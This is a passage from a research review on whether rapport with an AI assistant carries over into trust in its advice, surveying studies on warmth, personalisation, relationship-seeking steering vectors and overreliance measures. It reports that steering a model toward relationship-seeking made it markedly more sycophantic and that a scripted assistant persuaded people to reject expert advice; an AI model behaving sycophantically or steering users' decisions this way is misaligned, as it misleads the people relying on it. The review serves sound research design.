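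Unlike Ruth's assistant, the simulated AIs in these experiments only gave right or wrong answers; they didn't listen to people or remember what they had been told. The results are evidence that beliefs about competence carry over between tasks, but they don't show whether feeling understood by an assistant affects people's willingness to take its advice. An experimenter who gives both first-stage groups equal evidence of accuracy can ask the 0-to-100 belief question at the end of that stage to check whether the groups still differ in how competent they think the assistant is.

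## Building rapport in one conversation or over a month

The first stage of a transfer experiment has to make people feel close to an assistant without making it look more competent. Some researchers try to do this in a single conversation by changing how the assistant talks. Others have people come back to the same assistant for weeks. A single conversation is far cheaper and leaves participants no time to get bored or drop out, but it may not produce much rapport.

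### Warmth in a single conversation

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people in the United Kingdom a scenario about an invented city, Harborview, which faces worsening floods and may install barriers that adjust themselves using sensors. A group of experts has assessed the project and recommends setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked an AI assistant questions and answered both items again.

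The assistant always argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone and varied only the presentation. A warm assistant opened with a greeting that praised the question, and it added emojis to its answer. A tailored assistant mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an assistant that was warm, tailored, both or neither.

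| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approval to rejection, as a share of everyone | The same switchers, as a share of those who first approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 40% | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 38% | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 41% | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 44% | 56% |

The plainest assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring shrank this effect by more than seven points, but the effect of an assistant with both was not reliably different from that of the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may make an assistant look incompetent in a serious discussion, and that analogies about someone's hobby may dilute an argument about flooding, but they tested neither idea.

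Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to an assistant, whether the assistant was warm or neutral. But that comparison included 291 people and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the 8 points in the earlier invented table.

It is also unclear how much of the switching the assistant caused. Each of its answers ended by encouraging participants to re-evaluate the budget, and no comparison group reconsidered the budget without an assistant. The arguments probably had some effect, since only 11 of the 116 people who first rejected the budget later accepted it.

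Trust predicted who rejected the budget, but warmth did not detectably change trust, so trust did not mediate any effect of warmth. Yazan and colleagues call the scale that predicted decisions "competent trust", but participants used its three items to rate whether the assistant was unbiased, honest and of integrity. That is closer to what Gabriel and colleagues call alignment trust than to competence trust. Participants also completed the scale after deciding, when those who had just followed the assistant had a reason to call it honest.

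A second scale, for "emotional trust", measures whether people feel secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant for the decision. Neither scale measures whether they felt close to it or understood by it. Participants noticed the warmth, rating the warm assistants 5.4 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.5. But a cheerful greeting before an answer about flood barriers gives people little reason to feel understood. The experiment may not have created any rapport, so it is weak evidence that rapport has no effect on decisions.

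A friendly manner can also affect how capable an assistant seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly around 20 years old, rate a chatbot over 18 short exchanges. For about half of them, the chatbot's warmth and competence each had three levels. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, with most of the gain between the lowest and middle levels. The same change in warmth raised trust by 0.6 points and made the chatbot seem about half a point more useful, even though the researchers varied competence separately.

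For the remaining participants, the chatbot varied in empathy. Trust rose by half a point when it showed that it understood their feelings, but did not detectably change when it appeared to share them. This fits the idea that being understood matters more than being commiserated with, though participants only gave ratings and had no advice to act on.

Ratings can also miss a change in behaviour. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. Fitting the AI's arguments to the participant's background and values raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, but participants did not rate that AI detectably higher on trustworthiness, likeability or correctness.

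In the second stage of a transfer experiment, an assistant that has spent six weeks talking to Ruth knows her circumstances and could tailor its pension advice to them, while an unfamiliar assistant could not. If tailored arguments change decisions, researchers comparing the two assistants would mistake the effect of that knowledge for an effect of rapport. Both assistants should therefore use the same personal details when they give advice, or none.

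### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed much more than the assistant's greetings in a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. At its friendlier settings, the assistant joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own, told users more about itself over time and signalled that it cared about the relationship. At the opposite settings, it was formal and impersonal.

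Kirk and colleagues controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user by using a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the numbers the model uses internally to represent text. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Adding the vector makes replies that seek a relationship more likely, and subtracting it makes replies that avoid one more likely. The researchers set the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by a number before adding it. The trial used five of these multipliers, or doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as it normally does.

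Written instructions can also make a model friendlier, but over a month some users will ask it to behave differently. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model, tested at settings somewhat stronger than those in the trial, moved by less than a quarter of a point.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were randomly assigned to one of the five doses, to either discuss emotional and personal topics or debate UK policy, and to an assistant that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

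The table gives average differences on 0-to-100 scales in the four-week trial. The dose column compares the two positive settings with the two negative ones.

| What participants reported | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the assistant | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.40 | +0.55 (not reliable) |
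| Liking it | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Relying on it | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.22 (not reliable) | −4.34 |

Relationship-seeking assistants also left people 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. Most of these effects peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were smaller at 1, where the assistant's friendliness seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of about 0.28. An experimenter who set the dose to 1 would therefore probably get less rapport than one who made an ordinary assistant moderately warmer.

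Participants noticed the assistant's memory, but it had no detectable effect on how much they liked the assistant or how engaging they found it. Even without memory, relationship-seeking assistants seemed more personalised than the others. A transfer experiment could therefore use an assistant without memory, which cannot tailor its later advice to what people have confided.

The +8.61 for reliance is hard to interpret, although it looks like the most relevant number in the table. The measure combines whether participants wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Spending the week discussing a career problem gives someone advice to act on, which debating government policy mostly doesn't. The +2.71 is a fairer comparison because the groups at different doses had the same mix of topics.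 Even so, participants were reporting their own behaviour, and the advice they acted on came from the role in which they had got to know the assistant.

### How people get used to a friendly assistant

Participants found relationship-seeking assistants 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Part of the change was habituation, the weakening of a response through repeated exposure. Participants slowly tired of the relationship-seeking assistants and warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones at about the same rate. A single-session experiment would have measured the difference when it was largest.

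Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all doses, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking assistants. Their sadness about ending the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each person. They classed 45% as liking the assistant more while growing sadder to stop, and 23% as liking it less while growing sadder to stop.

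This makes it harder to treat rapport as one quantity that builds up over time. Someone who likes an assistant less each week but would be sad to lose it might become more or less willing to follow its pension advice. The trial doesn't show which, so an experimenter should measure liking, feeling understood and sadness at parting separately, just before the second stage.

### Why equal helpfulness makes a good starting point

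People felt much better understood by one kind of assistant but did not find it more helpful. This is the most useful result for a transfer experiment, because competence carry-over requires a difference in how capable the assistants seem.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in helpfulness runs from −1.85 to 2.29 points. Suppose the true difference is 2.29 points and helpfulness ratings work like beliefs about accuracy. At the rate of carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues estimated, the friendly assistant's users would start the second stage believing it was about 0.7 points more accurate. By the same study's estimate of how belief affects delegation, about 0.3 percentage points more of them would let it answer, which is much smaller than the 5-point transfer effect in the earlier invented table.

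Helpfulness differs from accuracy, however. An assistant can help someone feel less alone without showing whether it knows anything about pensions, and the user might still think it is clever. An experimenter would need to ask people directly how often they expect the assistant to be right.

Varying the topic would be a worse manipulation than varying the dose, because emotional conversations seemed 4.34 points less helpful than political ones. If one group confided in an assistant while another debated policy with it, the groups would also differ in what they had seen it do. A cleaner design would have both groups discuss the same personal topics with the dial at different settings.

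However, steering the model towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whether or not they are right. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a steering setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range. In the blap experiments, people judged like-minded sources to be better at an unrelated task, so some of the apparent rapport could come from being agreed with. Sycophancy would also affect the second stage if the steering continued, because the assistant might give softer advice. Scripting the advice would prevent that.

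The negative settings may also be too cold to serve as neutral contact. The main comparison pools both negative doses, so part of the 10-point difference in feeling understood may come from people reacting badly to a distant assistant. An experimenter could compare a dose of 0.5 with a milder formal setting and check that people don't find the formal assistant unpleasant.

The trial did not test transfer. Participants did not turn to the assistant for help in a second role, or receive advice that the researchers could score as sound or unsound. They discussed moral dilemmas with an AI each week, and also whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues reserved those results for a separate paper. Those results may show whether warmer assistants are more persuasive, but there is no correct amount to give to charity, and the trial had no unfamiliar assistant for comparison.

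Kirk and colleagues recruited the one-session and month-long groups for separate studies and did not randomly assign people between them. People who sign up to chat every weekday for a month may differ from those who sign up for a single session, so a difference in results between the groups may not be due to the extra sessions.

The effect of dose within each study is safer to interpret, because the researchers assigned dose at random. After a month of conversations, relationship-seeking assistants raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. Among people who had a single session, the difference was 1.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that repetition matters, but the one-session group answered a month after their only conversation and had time to forget it. Testing both groups the day after their last conversation would separate the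 two explanations.

### How many weeks it takes

Three other trials give mixed evidence on how long rapport takes to form.

In the fourth study of *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks or had no assigned AI. Participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the AI and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap in favour of people was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and lasted.

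Participants' sense of being understood, however, kept growing over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' study but declined in the four-week trial. All participants in the three-week study talked about their own lives, while half of those in the four-week trial debated policy. The two teams also measured the feeling differently. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither study settles the question.

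People also found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one and said they were more likely to act on its advice. Affirming someone's views is therefore a less suitable first stage than moderate warmth. It makes people feel understood, but it also makes the assistant seem more useful, so a later effect on pension advice is harder to attribute to rapport.

A five-minute conversation can change whether people say they would rather talk to a person or an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people which they would prefer to share an emotional experience with, then assigned them a partner at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had asked for a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily five-minute conversations with an AI. Their preferences for discussing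 personal issues shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

This is a good reason to use personal topics in the first stage, though it may partly reflect which participants opened up. Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned topics ranging from biology to relationship advice and found that topic explained little of the variation in ratings. But they had fewer than 30 people per topic on average, and the exchanges were brief. The preference Shi and colleagues measured is also for AI over people, so it is better evidence of general reliance than of a bond with one assistant.

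*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the slowest change. In the study, people who already used Replika or Character.ai, two popular companion apps, talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of the plain chatbot began to resemble their views of their own companions.

That could mean rapport takes about three conversations to form. But the study had no comparison group, and people who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new chatbot. Some may rate every chatbot generously, which is the same problem that dispositional trust creates for studies of competence carry-over. Participation also fell from 110 people in the first week to 84 in the fourth. If the people who left were those who disliked the chatbot, the average opinion of it would improve without anyone changing their mind.

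These results favour a first stage of a week or two. In the four-week trial, relationship-seeking shifted people's ratings of the assistant 14 points from tool towards friend, and that difference did not change significantly after the first weekly survey. Reluctance to say goodbye grew in the later weeks, but people also found the friendly assistant less engaging and felt less understood. That first survey came after five conversations, so it can't show whether two or three would have been enough.

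### What the extra weeks cost

Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, so twenty conversations of five to ten minutes cost £20 to £40 per person, before surveys and bonuses. Yazan and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a session that typically took 12 minutes, or about £1.80 per person. One participant in a month-long study therefore costs as much as 11 to 22 participants in a short one.

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the larger sample would make the estimate three to five times as precise. On cost alone, a month is worth paying for only if its effect is at least three times as large as that of one conversation. That might be the case if a single conversation produces almost no rapport. One week of daily conversations is easier to justify because it costs a quarter as much as four weeks.

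Longer studies also give participants more time to drop out. In the four-week trial, 91% of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation completed the final session, and Kirk and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the groups. Hwang and colleagues kept 76% of their participants over four weekly chats.

Even equal dropout can bias the result if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose that rapport has no effect and that 44% of people would accept advice from either assistant. In the neutral group, the 10 people who quit are no different from those who stay, so both acceptance rates remain 44%. In the rapport group, 10 people out of 100 quit because they find the assistant's friendliness creepy, and only one of them would have accepted its advice. That leaves 43 acceptances among 90 people, or 48%. If those 10 would have accepted a different assistant's advice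 as readily as anyone else, the rate for that assistant stays at 44%. The transfer formula then gives 4 points, although nobody has become more willing to take advice.

An experimenter can limit this by inviting everyone back for the second stage, including people who stopped chatting in the first week. That seems feasible, since 87% of the people who had a single session with the assistant in Kirk and colleagues' study returned for a survey after a month without contact.

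A short study has the opposite weakness, because it tests people while the assistant is still new. In the four-week trial, friendly assistants also improved people's mood during a conversation, but that benefit faded over the month. If the financial advice comes ten minutes after a pleasant first chat, people may accept it because they are in a good mood. The same-assistant comparison removes this effect if the mood carries over equally to both assistants. Leaving a day between the stages would also help and add little to the cost.

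Over several weeks, participants also use other AI systems. A third of the people in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. Random assignment should balance that earlier use, but the first stage can change how people use other assistants. If the rapport group begins confiding in ChatGPT in the second week, it is no longer unfamiliar to them, and using it as the comparison would hide part of the effect. Experimenters should ask each week what other assistants people are using, and choose a comparison assistant that participants are unlikely to know.

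Even a long trial differs from Ruth's experience because she chose to confide in an assistant, whereas the participants in these trials were paid to talk to whichever one they were assigned. Shi and colleagues found that people rated support from an AI above support from a person only if they had chosen the AI. Participants assigned to confide may therefore build less rapport than people who choose to. Experimenters could estimate transfer separately for people like Ruth by asking participants beforehand whether they would choose to confide in an AI, then randomly assigning them regardless of their answer.

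## Five days of relationship advice, then an unrelated task

Unlike the month-long trial of warmer and colder assistants, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) had a second stage. The researchers had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for five days, then gave them an unrelated task and offered them suggestions, half of which were bad. Their purpose was different, though. They wanted to know how people are affected by personalisation, which means fitting an assistant's replies to what it knows about the user.

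This study comes closer than any of the experiments described so far to testing whether rapport carries over from one role to another, although the researchers weren't asking that question. Participants had personal conversations for five days and then received a different kind of help, and the researchers measured their behavior.

### Three versions of one chatbot

Participants first filled in a long survey about their personality, values, work, recent life events and habits. Each of the five days then had its own topic, such as setting boundaries with someone draining or planning a difficult conversation. Participants chatted with the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day and answered questions about it afterwards.

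The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the assistant. The control version started from scratch every day. The memory version received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey version received a profile that another AI model had written from the person's survey answers. Of the 1,107 people who had the first conversation, 999 finished all five. Dropout did not differ detectably between versions. The results cover 992 of the people who finished.

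### Twenty uses for a paperclip

After the last conversation, participants had to list up to 20 valid uses for a paperclip, where "valid" meant physically possible. Anyone who got stuck could expand a box of 20 suggestions the researchers had prepared. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router or hanging holiday ornaments. The researchers considered the other ten impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Participants did not know that some suggestions were bad, and they could copy as many of the 20 as they liked.

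Each valid use was supposed to earn 10 cents, with an extra $2 for a list that contained only valid uses, so the most anyone could make was $4. In the end the researchers paid everyone the full amount.

A language model scored the lists by comparing each answer with the prepared suggestions. It counted a match whenever the meaning was the same, even if the wording differed. In 1,000 test cases with known answers, it miscounted twice. The researchers defined overreliance as the number of impossible suggestions in a person's final list.

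The table shows how the two personalised groups differed from the control group. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors and test statistics.

| Outcome | Memory compared with control | Survey profile compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.12 (−0.27 to 0.51) | +0.17 (−0.22 to 0.56) |
| Plausible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.48 (0.06 to 0.90) | +0.28 (−0.15 to 0.71) |
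| Closeness to the chatbot, on a seven-point scale | +0.03 (−0.23 to 0.28) | +0.06 (−0.20 to 0.32) |

The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or about three quarters of a suggestion. Both intervals in the first row exclude a difference that large, so personalisation of this kind probably doesn't lead people to accept many more bad suggestions.

The memory group's extra half a plausible suggestion is less certain. Its p-value of 0.027 is not corrected for multiple tests, because Akbulut and colleagues treated the comparison as exploratory. They made more than 20 exploratory comparisons between a personalised group and the control group, and about one in 20 would reach p < 0.05 by chance. Correcting for only the two comparisons in that row would lower the threshold to 0.025, just below this p-value.

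If the result is real, it resembles the harmless case from the pension example, in which only the good advice gains acceptance. But the researchers did not test whether the effect was larger for plausible suggestions than for impossible ones, and the two intervals overlap substantially. It is also unclear what would have caused the result. Tailored arguments changed decisions in the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, but everyone received the same paperclip suggestions.

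### Personalisation did not make people feel closer

The small difference in impossible suggestions would count against cross-role trust transfer only if the groups had differed in rapport, and they didn't on the study's main measure of it. Each day participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot, and the three groups averaged 4.16, 4.18 and 4.22. Their ratings of how friendly, kind and pleasant it was did not detectably differ either.

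The study had little chance of detecting an effect of closeness on how many impossible suggestions people accepted. Suppose the effect were very large, with each extra point of closeness leading people to accept one more suggestion. The survey group felt 0.06 points closer than the control group, so it would accept 0.06 more suggestions, a difference that no study of this size could detect. Even if the true difference in closeness were 0.32 points, the top of the interval, a comparison with a standard error of 0.20 would reach significance in little more than a third of such studies.

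The groups did differ on one measure close to rapport. People in the memory and survey groups agreed more than the control group that the assistant's replies felt personal and that it seemed to know them well. On a seven-point scale combining four such statements, they scored 0.80 and 0.94 points higher, respectively. The memory group's disclosures of personal information also increased faster over the five days.

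Feeling known isn't quite the same as feeling understood. Staff at a shoe shop may remember a customer's size without her feeling any bond with them. The first row is some evidence against the idea that being known is enough to make people accept bad advice from an assistant. It suggests that any such effect on this task is unlikely to be much more than half a suggestion out of ten. The row has almost no bearing on closeness or liking.

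### What five days did to everyone

Closeness did increase in all three groups, by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. That is about ten times the difference between the survey and control groups. Dropout can't explain the increase, because the analysis followed the same 992 people throughout. The change of topic from day to day might explain part of it, since some topics may bring people closer to a chatbot than others.

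People's agreement that they would act on that day's advice from the chatbot also rose, by about 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. But as in the month-long trial, these were self-reports about advice the chatbot gave in its original role.

The increase in closeness might have affected how people treated the paperclip suggestions, but the study cannot show whether it did because no group skipped the five days. If all three groups accepted one extra impossible suggestion because of their bond with the chatbot, the differences between them would still be zero.

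Comparing participants with people who had skipped the five days would not have been enough to identify transfer either. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose over the sessions, so a difference between the groups could come from competence carry-over. General reliance may also have grown, since after the study participants found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, emotional support and friendship from AI, and to share intimate information with it.

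One question about general reliance changed between the two surveys. Before the first session, researchers asked how comfortable participants would be seeking personal advice from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. After the five days, they asked about the chatbot participants had just used. Greater comfort in the second survey could therefore reflect a warmer view of AI or a preference for one familiar assistant. Asking both questions in both surveys would help tell these apart.

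On the first day, the memory version had nothing to remember yet, but people who used it were already less inclined to act on its advice than the control group, by 0.34 points. The memory version was already following written instructions to personalise its replies, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. Under the published instructions, the personalised versions also had to match the user's tone, but the control version did not. Researchers who vary rapport by rewriting an assistant's instructions may also change its advice, so they should read a sample of conversations from each group to see what else differs.

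### Whose suggestions were they?

According to the instructions for the paperclip task, people could get suggestions "from the assistant". The published wording did not specify whether this was the chatbot they had been talking to. After five days with that chatbot, some people would naturally have assumed it was. Others may have thought the box was a help feature of the survey website, especially since it showed a fixed list and they could not ask it anything.

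The study therefore falls somewhere between the two rows of the four-group design, where the invented pension figures showed rises of 8 points for the familiar assistant and 3 for another. If half the participants in such an experiment thought they were using the familiar assistant, the overall rise would be 5.5 points. An analyst who did not know what participants believed could read that as a weak bond with one assistant or as a strong increase in general reliance.

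Participants' beliefs about who wrote the suggestions matter more here than which software produced them. A prepared list can stand in for the familiar chatbot if people think the chatbot wrote it. If the real chatbot replies under an unfamiliar name, its reply may not evoke the bond. Akbulut and colleagues do not report asking people whose suggestions they thought they were reading.

### Some of the impossible uses are possible

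The measure of overreliance also depends on all ten bad suggestions being bad, and at least one is not. The list of impossible uses includes "replacement for compass needle", but a paper clip can do this. National MagLab's *Make a Compass Activity* describes how to magnetise a paper clip or sewing needle with a magnet and float it in a bowl of water, where it lines up with north and south.

"Starting a fire" is arguable too. According to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *9-Volt Battery Safety*, a metal object touching both terminals of a 9-volt battery can produce enough heat to start a fire, and it is unsafe to keep these batteries in a drawer near paperclips. People also bend paperclips into crude lock picks, so "picking a deadbolt lock" is hard to rule out. Someone who knew this could reasonably list three of the ten impossible uses, and the scoring would count each as overreliance.

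Knowledge of this sort should be about equally common in randomly assigned groups, so it doesn't account for a difference between them, but it does make one hard to interpret. If one group accepted half a suggestion more than the other, and all of the increase came from the compass and the lock, nobody would have been misled. Publishing the result for each suggestion separately would help, as would a graded scale like the one in *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), which scores uses for an object from 1 (impossible to realise) to 5 (usable without any adaptation). Independent raters could score each suggestion beforehand, and the researchers could keep as bad advice only those that almost everyone scored 1.

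Another weakness of the scoring is that it shows whether an idea in someone's list matches a suggestion, but not where the person got the idea. Many people will think unprompted of using a paperclip as a bookmark or to change a SIM card, and either idea would count as an accepted suggestion even if the person had never opened the box. This affects the plausible suggestions most, so the memory group's extra 0.48 may partly reflect ideas people had on their own. The accuracy checks on the scoring model don't address this, because they tested only whether it could recognise a paraphrase.

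This difficulty comes from adapting the Alternate Uses task, which normally measures creativity, for another purpose. In *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (2022), for example, students had two minutes to think of as many creative uses as possible for a book, a fork or a tin can. They got no advice, so the ideas they listed were their own.

It is also an easy subject to judge. Most adults can tell without help that a paperclip won't slice a loaf. When people can evaluate each suggestion in a second or two, their trust in its source should matter less. Ruth finds it much harder to judge what she reads about pension charges.

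### What the bonus rewarded

Copying a suggestion took a few seconds, and participants could do it for reasons unrelated to trust. Someone at the end of a fifth session might paste in all 20 suggestions just to finish, and would get the highest possible overreliance score without having believed any of them.

The bonus was meant to discourage this, but its effect depends on how participants understood it. Their instructions offered the extra $2 "if all of your use cases are valid", then said that 20 valid uses would earn $4. The paper's appendix describes the $2 as a reward for 20 valid answers.

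On the first reading, the bonus strongly favours caution. Under the study's scoring, someone who listed only the ten plausible suggestions would earn $3, while someone who copied all 20 would earn $1. Adding a doubtful use to an otherwise valid list would risk $2 to gain 10 cents, so it would be worthwhile only for someone at least 95% sure that the use was valid. On the second reading, both people would earn $1, and anyone who did not expect to reach 20 valid uses would lose nothing by filling the list with guesses.

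Participants may well have split between these readings, especially since the researchers had also told them that copying carried no penalty. Some could have taken that to mean that wrong answers weren't penalized either. A list full of bad suggestions might then be a sensible response to the payment rules.

People don't always copy what they can, though. In a similar task in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), participants saw seven AI ideas in each round but submitted just over five ideas on average. The AI's ideas had also scored higher for originality than the ones people submitted. People may have chosen not to copy because they preferred to come up with their own ideas. In the paperclip task, wanting to be original would lower the overreliance score, just as wanting to finish quickly would raise it.

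Both motives add variation unrelated to the chatbot. The published effect sizes imply that the number of impossible suggestions had a standard deviation of about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. An experimenter needs more people to detect any effect of rapport when that spread is wider.

### The smallest changes that would make it a test of transfer

Most of the study could stay the same, including the five days, the relationship topics and the daily questions. The first change would be to vary rapport instead of personalisation. One group would talk to a moderately warm assistant and the other to a mildly formal one, roughly as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests. Neither assistant would have memory.

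The daily closeness question would then show whether the first stage had worked before participants began the paperclip task. A study this size would almost certainly detect a half-point difference in closeness between the groups. If none appeared, the researchers could not treat equal acceptance afterwards as evidence against transfer. Piloting the two assistants on a smaller sample would reveal this problem more cheaply. The two groups should, by contrast, give similar answers to the existing competence question.

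The second change is to add a sentence to the task instructions. Half of each group would read that the suggestions came from the chatbot they had been talking to, and half that they came from one they had never used. The suggestions would be identical. This would supply the same-assistant comparison, and asking participants at the end which chatbot the suggestions came from would show whether they had noticed the sentence.

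The task needs some changes. Participants could write their own list before the box opened, then accept or reject each suggestion one at a time, so that their own ideas wouldn't count as accepted suggestions. They could earn 10 cents for accepting a possible use and lose 10 cents for accepting an impossible one. They would then expect to gain by accepting any suggestion they thought was more likely to be possible than not, and accepting all 20 would earn them nothing.

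Adding a group that skipped the five days would show how much five days with either assistant changed people's acceptance, though not whether rapport caused the change. At the study's rate of $20 an hour, a ten-minute paperclip task would cost little more than $3 per person before any bonus, compared with about $43 for five sessions averaging 26 minutes. The researchers would have to assign people to this group at random from the same pool, and invite back for the task anyone who dropped out during the five days.

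## Measuring whether people follow advice and whether they check it

Accepting or rejecting one suggestion at a time suits the paperclip task, but much financial advice concerns an amount. Suppose Ruth plans to pay £100 a month into her pension. The assistant recommends £160, and she settles on £130. Researchers usually express a change like this as the weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

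For Ruth this is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100), or 0.5, because she moved halfway towards the assistant's figure. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it in full scores 1.

### Where weight of advice breaks down

The formula works badly when people agree or nearly agree with the adviser from the start. If Ruth had already planned to pay £160, the formula would divide by zero. If she had planned to pay £158 and then cut that to £150 after looking at her budget, her score would be −4. If nine other people each scored 0.5, her score would bring the mean for all ten down to 0.05.

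Researchers need a rule for such cases, and the choice of rule can change the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares several, using data from 69 people who received advice from two kinds of AI and a human expert. One rule drops every case in which the advice was less than five units from the person's first estimate, then counts scores above 1 as 1 and scores below 0 as 0. Another weights each case by the square of the distance between the advice and the first estimate. Suppose someone scores 1 when that distance is 10 and 0.5 when it is 60. A simple average gives 0.75, while the squared weights give 0.51. Either method is defensible, but an experimenter who chose after seeing the results could pick whichever made rapport's effect look larger.

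Counting negative scores as 0 also hides people who move away from the advice. That matters if an assistant's friendliness puts some people off, as it seems to have done at the highest setting in the month-long trial.

A group can average 0.5 because everyone moves halfway, or because half the people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore measures separately whether people changed their answer and how far they moved if they did. People changed their answers more often after advice from an AI in tasks about art, cities and census data, but more often after advice from humans when judging sarcasm. In a transfer experiment, the measure of how far people moved can mislead, because rapport can affect who moves. If rapport persuades stubborn people to make small changes, the average move among those who change their answers will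 fall, even though nobody has become less willing to listen.

In the bachelor's thesis *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, Oleksa (2026) used weight of advice to compare a neutral chatbot with two friendlier ones. One expressed care, and the other talked as though it and the user faced the problem together. The 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas, and their average weight of advice did not differ significantly between chatbots. But they barely noticed that the chatbots behaved differently, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of warmth. People who were unsure of their first answer moved further towards the caring chatbot's advice than towards the neutral one's. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, but it is worth testing again because Ruth is unsure about pensions. The dilemmas also had no right answers, so the study could not test whether people followed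 the advice too far.

### Accepting good advice and accepting bad advice

Weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice is right. Ruth's score of 0.5 means she gave the assistant's advice too little weight if £160 a month is the right contribution for her, but too much if she can afford only £100.

Equal acceptance can therefore conceal opposite judgement, as in these invented figures for two groups that receive equal amounts of sound and unsound advice.

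| | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Group B isn't far-fetched. The unsound advice might promise high returns while the sound advice is to stay put.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) shows that results depend heavily on which cases researchers count. Participants in Japan read short profiles and predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted a second meeting. They then saw advice from one or more AIs, each right 70% of the time, and answered again.

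People's final answers matched one AI's advice 80% to 86% of the time, depending on the task, but many had already given the same answer before they saw the advice. When their first answer differed from the advice, they switched to the AI's answer only 33% to 54% of the time. Measuring agreement alone would therefore greatly overestimate the AI's influence.

Tsuchiya and Baba then analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately. When all three AIs gave the correct income prediction, people who had disagreed switched to it 90% of the time, compared with 46% when only two AIs gave it. When all three AIs were wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time, compared with 60% when only two were wrong. People accepted both good and bad advice more often when the AIs were unanimous, but the researchers did not randomly assign unanimity, and the profiles on which AIs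 agree may differ from the ones on which they don't.

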